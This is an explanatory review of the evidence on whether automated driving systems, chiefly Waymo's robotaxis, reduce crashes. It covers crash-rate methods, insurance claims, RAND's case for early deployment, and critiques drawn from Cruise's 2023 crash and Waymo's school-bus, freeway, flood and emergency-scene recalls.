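# Do self-adjusting automated driving systems make roads safer and cleaner? The evidence on crashes, emissions and mobility

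## What a self-adjusting driving system is and how its effects are measured

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task, within set conditions, while the system is engaged. Its most visible use is in robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the largest US operator, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Supporters hope for fewer crashes, lower emissions and easier travel for people who cannot drive. Part of that hope rests on adaptive driving systems, which change their behaviour in response to conditions or experience, either during a drive or through later updates.

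Whether self-adjusting driving systems bring the hoped-for benefits depends on the system, where it drives and what it is compared with. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo an overall crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The overall rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. By city, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not make the same comparison for other robotaxi companies because they had not published their driverless mileage.

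### Automation levels and the operating domain

Engineers and regulators classify driving automation on the 0-to-5 scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an industry standard. The levels apply to individual features rather than whole vehicles, because one car can have several features and its owner may leave them all switched off.

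At Level 2, supervised driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise work this way. Level 3 systems need no constant supervision in certain conditions, but a person must sit in the driver's seat and respond when prompted. Cars with Level 3 systems are very rare. At Level 4, driverless operation, the system drives within set conditions and needs no human to supervise it or take over, as with Waymo's robotaxis. A Level 5 vehicle could drive itself anywhere, in any conditions, but none exists.

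The difference between Levels 2 and 4 affects what a crash rate measures. A Level 2 crash rate reflects both the software and the person watching it, so a good result may be due to either. In a driverless car, nobody on board can catch the software's mistakes, but people still help from a distance, which is called remote assistance. At the robotaxi company Zoox (2026), staff can approve or suggest another route when a car requests help, though they never steer it.

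The "set conditions" are the places, road types, speeds and weather for which the developer designed the system. Together they make up its operating domain, which the standard calls the operational design domain. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, gives the examples of a feature built for freeway traffic jams and another built for one neighbourhood in good weather. Operating domains grow over time. Waymo (2023), for instance, announced a software release that could handle heavier fog. A safety record applies only to the domain in which it was collected. The cities in Waymo's published comparison get no appreciable snow, so the results don't show how safely its system drives in snow.

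### One encounter, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi is driving along a narrow street at 25 mph. Ahead, a cyclist is riding towards the back of a delivery van stopped at the kerb.

The software first works out where the car is, usually with the help of a detailed map. It then detects what is around the car, a step called perception. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the shape and position of the van and the bicycle. Cameras pick up the van's flashing hazard lights, and radar measures how fast things are moving. The software combines these readings into a description of the scene: one stationary van, one cyclist doing about 10 mph, and one car approaching in the opposite lane.

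Prediction assigns likelihoods to what each of them might do. The cyclist will probably swing out around the van but might stop behind it, and the van's door might open. Planning then compares possible paths for the robotaxi. Passing wide would put it in front of the oncoming car, so the better plan is to slow down and leave the cyclist room. Control turns that plan into braking and steering commands. The cycle repeats many times a second, so if the cyclist stops, the predictions and the plan change.

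Companies differ in how they arrange these steps and which of them they leave to learned models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model with two input branches. A fast branch fuses the sensor data for immediate reactions. A slower one, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning beside an otherwise clear lane, it can signal the car to take another route. Both branches feed a component that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. A separate layer then checks the path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company decided against a pure "end-to-end" design, in which one network turns raw pixels into steering commands, because engineers find it hard to trace how such a network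 reaches a decision. Zoox also runs an independent collision check with its own perception software.

### Three kinds of adjustment

"Self-adjusting" can mean three quite different things, and the cyclist helps to separate them.

One kind of adjustment is reaction. When a robotaxi slows because a cyclist moved, it is responding to new input with the same software. Its parameters, the numbers that training sets inside a learned model, have not changed.

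Another is online learning, in which the parameters themselves change while the car drives. For example, after the car encounters a few dozen cyclists in an unfamiliar city, its prediction model would update its estimate of how widely they swing out, without an engineer checking the change first. *OEL-AD* (2025) proposes such a system for cars that move between regions. It also describes the field's usual practice of training a model offline and deploying it with its parameters fixed.

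The last is fleet learning through software releases. The company collects recordings from all its cars, retrains the model, tests it and sends the fleet a new version that stays fixed until the next update. An update can make the model worse at things it used to do well, and *ContinualDrive* (2026) aims to measure this problem.

Today's robotaxis react to their surroundings, and their developers document the release cycle in some detail. Waymo trains its driving model in two loops. In the inner loop, the model practises in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties. In the outer loop, an automated "critic" flags poor driving in the fleet's recordings, and engineers' tools generate better alternatives as training data. Waymo then tests the retrained model in simulation and deploys it only after a safety review.

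*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes that review from inside Waymo. At discrete points in time, the company judges one specific configuration of hardware and software against twelve criteria. A safety board gives final approval and decides which conditions the release may drive in, how many miles the fleet may cover and how gradually the company rolls out the new version. Zoox similarly requires a "safety clearance" before every safety-relevant software release.

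Neither company says in these accounts that its cars also learn online. Waymo does not state that parameters stay fixed during a trip, but its approval procedure strongly implies it, because if they changed on the road, the car would soon be running a configuration the board had not approved. Waymo does update its maps continuously, so some of the information the software uses can change even when the software does not. The crash record of current robotaxis is therefore evidence about reaction and fleet learning, but it provides almost no evidence about online learning.

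### Crash rates, miles and chance

Researchers calculate a crash rate by dividing the number of crash-involved vehicles by the miles driven, and express it per million miles. This accounts for exposure, the amount of driving, because a fleet that doubles its mileage will probably have more crashes even if its driving improves. Waymo's rate for crashes with any reported injury is 0.67 per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers.

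The unit is crash-involved vehicles because comparing a robotaxi fleet's vehicle rate with a national rate that counts crashes makes the fleet look much worse than it is. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles, that is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crash-involved vehicles.

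The human benchmark of 3.77 is an estimate of how often human-driven vehicles would crash over comparable driving. Waymo builds it from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties it serves. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the injury count to account for unreported crashes. IIHS instead removed robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. Each of these choices changes the result and affects how fair the comparison is.

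Then there is luck. Suppose human drivers in some city have 4 crashes per million miles, and two robotaxi fleets each have 1 per million:

| Fleet | Miles driven | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 million | 1 | 1.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| B | 10 million | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 |

The confidence interval is the range of underlying crash rates that fit the count reasonably well. A method that gives 95% intervals captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. Fleet A's interval includes the human rate of 4. A fleet with the human drivers' underlying rate would have one crash or none in a million miles about 9% of the time, so Fleet A may have been lucky. Fleet B's interval lies far below 4, so luck is not a plausible explanation for its low rate.

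Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. At the human benchmark rate, about two such crashes would be expected over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. Across all five areas in Waymo's results, its cars had about 3 such crashes where the benchmark implies 58, a difference that chance cannot explain. Nearly all the uncertainty in these comparisons comes from Waymo's fleet, because it has driven far fewer miles than human drivers have.

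A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If the two sides of a comparison count different kinds of crashes, adding more miles narrows the interval without removing the bias. Fleet learning adds a complication because Waymo pools all its driverless miles to date, across many software releases. Pooling is reasonable, since splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group to compare, and recent releases account for most of the miles. But the published rate is still an average across releases, and the current one may be better or worse than that average.

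### What US companies must report

Nearly all of this research draws on one federal database. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, issued the Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads. Under the version in force since 2025, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, a crash can qualify if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Crashes involving automated driving systems must be reported if they cause an injury or enough property damage. Those involving Level 2 systems must be reported only if they involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Level 2 reports are also less complete, because most of these cars belong to private owners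 and, as NHTSA notes, the manufacturer may never hear about a crash.

The order does not require companies to report their mileage. IIHS found 736 public-road crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which the automation was engaged, and judged that 22% of them were serious enough that a person would have reported them to the police. Zoox vehicles accounted for ten of those, but the public does not have the mileage needed to judge whether that is a good or bad record. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. In a 2026 comment to the regulator, IIHS called for all companies to report mileage in a standardized way.

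### The main positions

Waymo says its cars already make roads safer where they operate, and that waiting for perfect technology would lead to more deaths. IIHS agrees that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but thinks current data are too poor to monitor a large expansion.

The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, is more cautious. Its *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) argues that a good average safety record can hide increased risk for some groups, that a faulty update could cause a cluster of similar crashes, and that governments should ask whether cheaper or faster safety measures exist.

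*Position* (2026) argues that deployed systems should keep learning because fixed software becomes unsafe as the world changes. UNECE guidance, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends that no AI update significantly change a certified function without renewed certification.

On emissions and mobility, optimists expect smoother driving to save fuel and driverless services to reach people who now travel little. Sceptics argue that cheap rides will increase the number of miles driven, possibly by enough to cancel out the fuel saved per mile.

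## The case that driverless cars already prevent crashes

The main evidence that driverless cars already prevent crashes is Waymo's own record. As of late November, the company's latest figures were those it released on September 24 (Waymo, 2026). They cover its 271.3 million driverless miles, which it calls "rider-only", through June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

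### From crash rates to crashes prevented

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is the gap between the two rates per million miles, divided by the human one:

(3.77 − 0.67) ÷ 3.77 = 0.82.

Multiplying each rate by 271.3 gives about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. The difference is the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates it has prevented. This estimate assumes that people would otherwise have driven those miles, but some of those miles may be extra travel.

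Crashes with a serious injury or worse were 95% less frequent than in the benchmark, although Waymo has driven too few miles for a separate test of deaths. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were 82% less frequent. Robotaxis spend some of their time empty, which could lower the injury figures because nobody is inside to be hurt. Empty seats can't explain a drop that large in airbag crashes, though, because a Waymo car's airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board.

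The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that spread comes from the benchmark for human drivers, which varies between 1.95 and 6.71 crashes per million miles across the five areas, while Waymo's own rate varies only between 0.52 and 0.86. The estimated reduction therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of the benchmark. IIHS built its own benchmark, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) described the result as broadly in line with Waymo's research.

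Few safety technologies have had an effect this large. Waymo says automatic emergency braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. Those are about a quarter of all crashes, so the braking prevents about an eighth of crashes overall.

### Which crashes disappear

A lower crash total could come from better driving or from a flaw in the comparison. Sorting the crashes by type helps to tell which, because better driving should prevent some types far more than others. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) does this for Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles, through January 2025. Waymo's own researchers wrote the study using the company's mileage data, and the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published it.

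The researchers took Waymo's crashes from its Standing General Order reports and matched the human benchmark to Waymo's driving by vehicle type, road type and location. They sorted both sets of crashes into eleven groups. Five cover collisions between vehicles: at intersections, front-to-rear, sideways, head-on and while backing up. Three cover crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The last three are single-vehicle crashes, secondary crashes (which follow from an earlier collision) and all other crashes.

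Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Intersection crashes with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Kusano and colleagues also found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, in single-vehicle crashes and in secondary crashes. They did not report a significant reduction in front-to-rear crashes, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. No crash type was significantly more frequent than among human drivers.

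Waymo now has nearly five times that mileage, enough to detect a smaller change in front-to-rear crashes. Its June 2026 counts of injury crashes are:

| Crash type | Expected at human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
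| Between vehicles, sideways | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo's lower crash rate is easiest to explain for single-vehicle crashes. In 271 million miles, Waymo had none that set off an airbag, while the benchmark implies 54. When a car leaves the road or hits a pole, no other driver is involved, and common causes are speed, alcohol, fatigue and inattention. Waymo's software is designed to follow the speed limit, and alcohol and fatigue don't affect it.

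In a collision between two vehicles, usually one driver starts the crash and the other has to respond, so human drivers as a group are in each role about half the time. A car that never started a crash, but responded no better than a person, would therefore have about half as many two-vehicle crashes as a human driver.

The 96% reduction at intersections is too large to come only from obeying red lights. Waymo's cars must also be avoiding most of the crashes that other drivers would have caused, for example by braking when someone else runs the light. A simulation by Waymo researchers is consistent with this. They reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Route choice may also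 contribute, because the benchmark accounts for where Waymo's cars drive but not which manoeuvres they make. A fleet that made fewer difficult left turns would have fewer intersection crashes for that reason alone.

Front-to-rear crashes have fallen by 48%, close to the 50% drop expected if robotaxis never hit the car in front but were still hit from behind as often as human drivers. A robotaxi can keep its distance and brake in time, but it can do very little if it is waiting at a red light and the driver behind is looking at a phone. Waymo's summary counts don't show which car hit the other, so it is an inference that robotaxis are mostly the ones being hit. That would explain why front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about 17% of those expected of human drivers.

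*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated driving systems (ADS) in driverless operation from 2021 to 2024 with the mix for human drivers. It includes every company that reports under the Standing General Order. A type of crash that falls by more than the total also shrinks as a share of crashes, and the shares of intersection and single-vehicle crashes fit the reductions that Kusano and colleagues found. The method can't show whether the total fell, but it needs no mileage data, so an error in Waymo's mileage could not have produced the pattern.

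### What insurance claims add

The crash counts above include every crash, whoever was at fault. Third-party liability claims measure responsibility more closely, because they are demands for payment that other people make against the vehicle's insurance. Since other people file them, a company also can't lower the number by failing to report a crash.

The reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims with Waymo, and Waymo safety researchers helped write the study. Over the first 3.8 million miles, property-damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers in the same postal areas, and there were no bodily-injury claims. The follow-up study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) lists its counts as nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, 88% and 92% below the human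 rate. Those percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 bodily-injury claims over the same distance.

Swiss Re also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars are more modern than the average car on the road, which might explain some of its advantage. Against the newer cars, Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims. Together, the two comparisons imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer bodily-injury claims than the average car, so newer vehicles account for only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

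There were only two injury claims. Allowing for chance in that count alone, the true reduction compared with the average driver could plausibly be anywhere from about 71%, which would still be a large improvement, to 99%.

### Why insurers want more data

Much of the insurance industry is still cautious. Members of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade association, write 53% of US car insurance. NAMIC told a Senate committee in February that it was "cautiously optimistic" about driverless cars but saw "legitimate questions" about whether the industry's own data are complete and reliable (*Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies*, 2026). By July, its position was that insurers still lacked credible loss data, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026). Before they price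 automated miles differently from human ones, insurers want to know how often claims arise, how large they are, what caused them and what repairs cost.

Missing crash reports would weaken Waymo's safety record, but its injury rate would equal the benchmark only if the company had left out about 841 injury crashes, more than four for each one it counted. Omission on that scale is very unlikely, because NHTSA can investigate gaps in a company's reports and other road users have made few claims.

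The demand for loss data is harder to answer, because an insurer has to set a price for driving that hasn't happened yet. Jang's paper shows the difficulty. Actuaries estimate a city's claim rate by blending its own record with the average of a larger group:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the group average.

The credibility weight, Z, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the city accumulates data. Jang applied a version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas and found weights of 0.12 to 0.46, so more than half of each city's estimate would come from the group average. Z is also low when the cities have similar underlying rates, so a low weight doesn't always mean that data are scarce.

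Software releases make pricing even harder. Insurers usually assume that risk is fairly stable, which is roughly true of human drivers as a group. Jang treats each release as a sudden change in risk, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's. Once an insurer divides the record by city, release and period, each group contains very few crashes.

Even if Waymo's historical record is sound, an insurer may still lack the data it needs to price coverage for a new city, a new release or another company's cars. Swiss Re's published results count claims, but NAMIC's members also need to know what each claim costs. NAMIC adds that the law is unclear about who owns or may use the data that driverless cars record. The association has a commercial interest in this question because it wants its members to use those data to set premiums. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, agree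 with the insurers that there are too few public mileage figures. NAMIC supports the AV Safety Data Act, a bill in Congress that would require every company to report its mileage.

### Would waiting cost lives?

Supporters of early deployment go further and argue that delaying it causes deaths. The best-known version of this argument comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND, a US policy research organisation. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents their model of US road deaths under 500 possible futures, two of which illustrate the argument.

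In one scenario, driverless cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In a second scenario, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, in 2040. Buyers then adopt them faster, and they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives. Introducing the cars early saved more lives over the long term in all 500 simulated futures.

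Nearly all the benefit of driverless cars comes once they are both very safe and very common, and introducing them early brings that time forward. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that are 10% safer and drive 1% of the miles would prevent about 37 deaths a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would prevent more than 26,000.

RAND funded the work from donations and its own income, and the full report went through peer review. Kalra's husband was president and co-founder of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and had earlier worked on Google's self-driving project. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies influenced the report.

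The argument assumes that cars improve faster when they drive more miles on the road. This is plausible, since companies retrain their software on recordings from the fleet, and rare situations turn up only over long distances. But developers can also learn from simulation and from test cars with a safety driver on board, though Kalra and Groves considered such test cars a slow way to gather miles.

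Waymo's published results neither confirm nor refute the assumption. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an early study by the same Waymo team (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), covered 7.14 million miles through October 2023. Waymo's summary gives 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 2.80, a reduction of 85%, though later papers cite 80%. Either figure rests on only three or four crashes, too few to reveal a trend. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes through March 2026, a figure that did not change over three months and about 50 million miles. These totals pool every software release, so they would hide a modest recent improvement. Waymo also added Austin and Atlanta after the early study, so maintaining the same percentage may have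 required better software.

The case for starting early doesn't depend entirely on that assumption, however. In RAND's two scenarios, the cars that launch early become nearly perfect only about five years sooner. Their larger advantage is having 20 extra years to spread. A car that is already safer than the drivers it replaces saves lives even if it never improves, unless it adds a great deal of travel or a bad crash turns the public against the technology. Kalra thought the right moment to launch was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a backlash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all.

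She and Groves also pointed out that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had passed either threshold. Waymo has now driven far enough to show that its fleet is well past RAND's 10% threshold for injury crashes in the places it serves. A company just starting out can't show this from its crash record until it has driven many millions of miles.

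## The case that the evidence does not yet justify wide deployment

One can accept Waymo's average safety record and still argue for caution. One of the best-known advocates of this position is Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, written in early 2026, he argues that a robotaxi should handle each kind of situation at least as safely as a careful, competent human driver would, and that the company should remove any situation that fails this test from the operating domain until the robotaxi can handle it. By this standard, a robotaxi that performs poorly around school buses falls short even if it has a good record at intersections.

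This standard is demanding because a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, and a fleet could fail the test in one rare situation while preventing many injuries elsewhere. Koopman's remedy limits the loss of that safety benefit, though, because the company stops driving only in the situations its cars handle badly.

### A failure that people rarely make

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact and followed its routine of pulling over, driving 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned underneath. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) points out that a human driver would probably have stayed put.

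In a crash rate, this counts as one crash, started by a human driver. The rate does not show that the software responded dangerously to a person under the car.

Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month and changed the software to keep them still after such a collision. It never tested the fix in driverless service, because California had suspended its driverless permits and it carried no more passengers without a driver before GM closed it in December 2024. Cruise paid the victim roughly $10 million. California regulators also fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, which is a problem for any safety record that relies on what companies disclose.

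### One release, every car

Cars in a fleet share software, so a faulty release can make all of them drive worse in the same way at the same time, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately.

A clean safety record is weaker evidence when many cars can fail at once. If each of 1,000 cars independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious crash each year, the fleet will average one such crash a year and almost never have more than five. Suppose a second fleet of 1,000 cars has no crashes unless a bad software release makes every car crash, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. Its long-run average is the same, but a few years of records would almost certainly make it look safer. Real faults are much milder than this, and a company would ground its cars long before the thousandth crash, but a short record can still miss a rare fault shared by many cars.

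Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading on an undivided two-lane road, whichever way they are travelling. A software release dated August 20, 2025 led Waymo's cars to sometimes break this rule, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to stop the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

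Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on September 22. Waymo's engineers noticed a rise in incidents and found the cause in October, and every car had a fix by November 17. NHTSA reported that the fleet drove two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles with the fault. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, so the fault did not raise its crash rate.

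The system passed 100 million miles in July, just before the faulty release. Koopman takes this as proof that a long record on older software is poor evidence about the current version. His conclusion is too strong for the overall injury rate, which has stayed far below the human benchmark through many releases, but it is right for individual driving skills, since a single release broke one of them.

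He also speculates that Waymo had made a larger change, to end-to-end learning. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser to NHTSA, likewise thought the errors looked typical of a change in software architecture. In its filing, Waymo mentions only the new prediction method.

### Did the school-bus recall work?

Violations continued after the update. The Austin school district reported 19 violations in a letter to NHTSA. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 to reassure it about the software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars in those five cases may still have been running the old version, because the rollout took another 12 days. But by mid-January the district's count had reached 24.

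At least one later case was caused by a human error, which correcting the software's calculation about blocking buses could not have prevented. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

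In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix for school-bus violations was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure because many depend on a camera mounted on the bus, and schools close for much of the summer.

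The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads around schools during pick-up and drop-off, which Cummings put at about an hour and a half a day. Waymo's refusal is central to Koopman's criticism, because the company knew its cars were mishandling a specific situation and continued to let them drive in it.

### Closed freeways and flooded roads

Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 that bear on this argument:

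| Filed | Fault | Cars | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 10, 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, finished November 17, 2025 |
| May 6, 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy unfinished at filing |
| July 2, 2026 | Driving at speed in freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, finished June 29, 2026 |
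| November 19, 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Unfinished at filing |
| November 19, 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update, finished November 6, 2026 |

The freeway recalls are the clearest case of a fix that did not last. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone, and others had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began resuming service on June 25.

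Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6, so the June update had clearly not ended the problem. Waymo made another update on November 6. Wilkins writes that three more cars entered a closed stretch a few days later, but Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars to November 5. If those are the same three cars, they entered before the update and don't show that it failed.

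California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they are also missing from its crash rate. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so its 82% reduction in injury crashes provides little evidence of safety there.

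The hand-signal recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet. The update is only a month old, so it is too early to judge whether it works.

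Waymo responded to flooding mainly by trying to keep its cars away from it. On April 20, 2026, an empty car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may be years old. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report. The restrictions mean cars will meet floodwater less often, but they don't change how a car responds when it meets some unexpectedly.

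### Harm without a crash

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped with their hazard lights on at intersections where the traffic lights were out, blocking traffic, according to LexisNexis' *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. The company halted its service. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars manually, and one 911 operator waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. The city's emergency chief testified that police had to help clear cars from at least four intersections, Futurism reported.

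A power cut shows how many cars in a fleet can fail at once even when no software release has introduced a new fault. Waymo (2026) said in February that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty for 3,000 cars. That may be plenty when cars need help one at a time, but if dozens stop at once, a queue can quickly form. Waymo says it has since changed some policies and trained more with emergency crews, but it will take another large outage to show how well those changes work.

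Individual cars have also caused problems for emergency crews. During a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance, and a police officer took nearly a minute to disengage the system and drive the car into a garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the episode lasted under three minutes by Waymo's account, the ambulance found another route and police reported no serious consequences. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which emergency workers had to move one of the company's cars themselves.

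On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and called for meetings with developers by the end of the month. It named no company and set no specific penalty. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that human drivers can be fined or jailed for the same conduct, but that the penalties for a driverless company were unclear.

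Two of Waymo's 2026 recalls deal with parts of this problem. The July remedy improved the response to emergency vehicles in construction zones, and a November one concerns hand signals. Outsiders can't easily tell whether interference is becoming less common, because NHTSA's letter includes no count and the Standing General Order requires reports only of crashes.

Other problems arise inside the car. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both previously worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that a driver also looks after passengers and may notice trouble on the street. They write that in Waymo's first nine months in Austin, the company called 911 about 99 times for passengers who had passed out or couldn't get out. Without a comparable count for taxis, it is hard to know how many of those calls a driver would have made unnecessary.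 Yarin and Anand acknowledge that many riders, especially women, feel safer without a stranger at the wheel.

### How much survives the reply

Defenders of driverless cars respond that human drivers make the same mistakes. Austin has issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles for passing its school buses, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the January 12 incident. Education Week (2026) reported that Waymo's safety chief said its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and are "superior to human drivers" around them.

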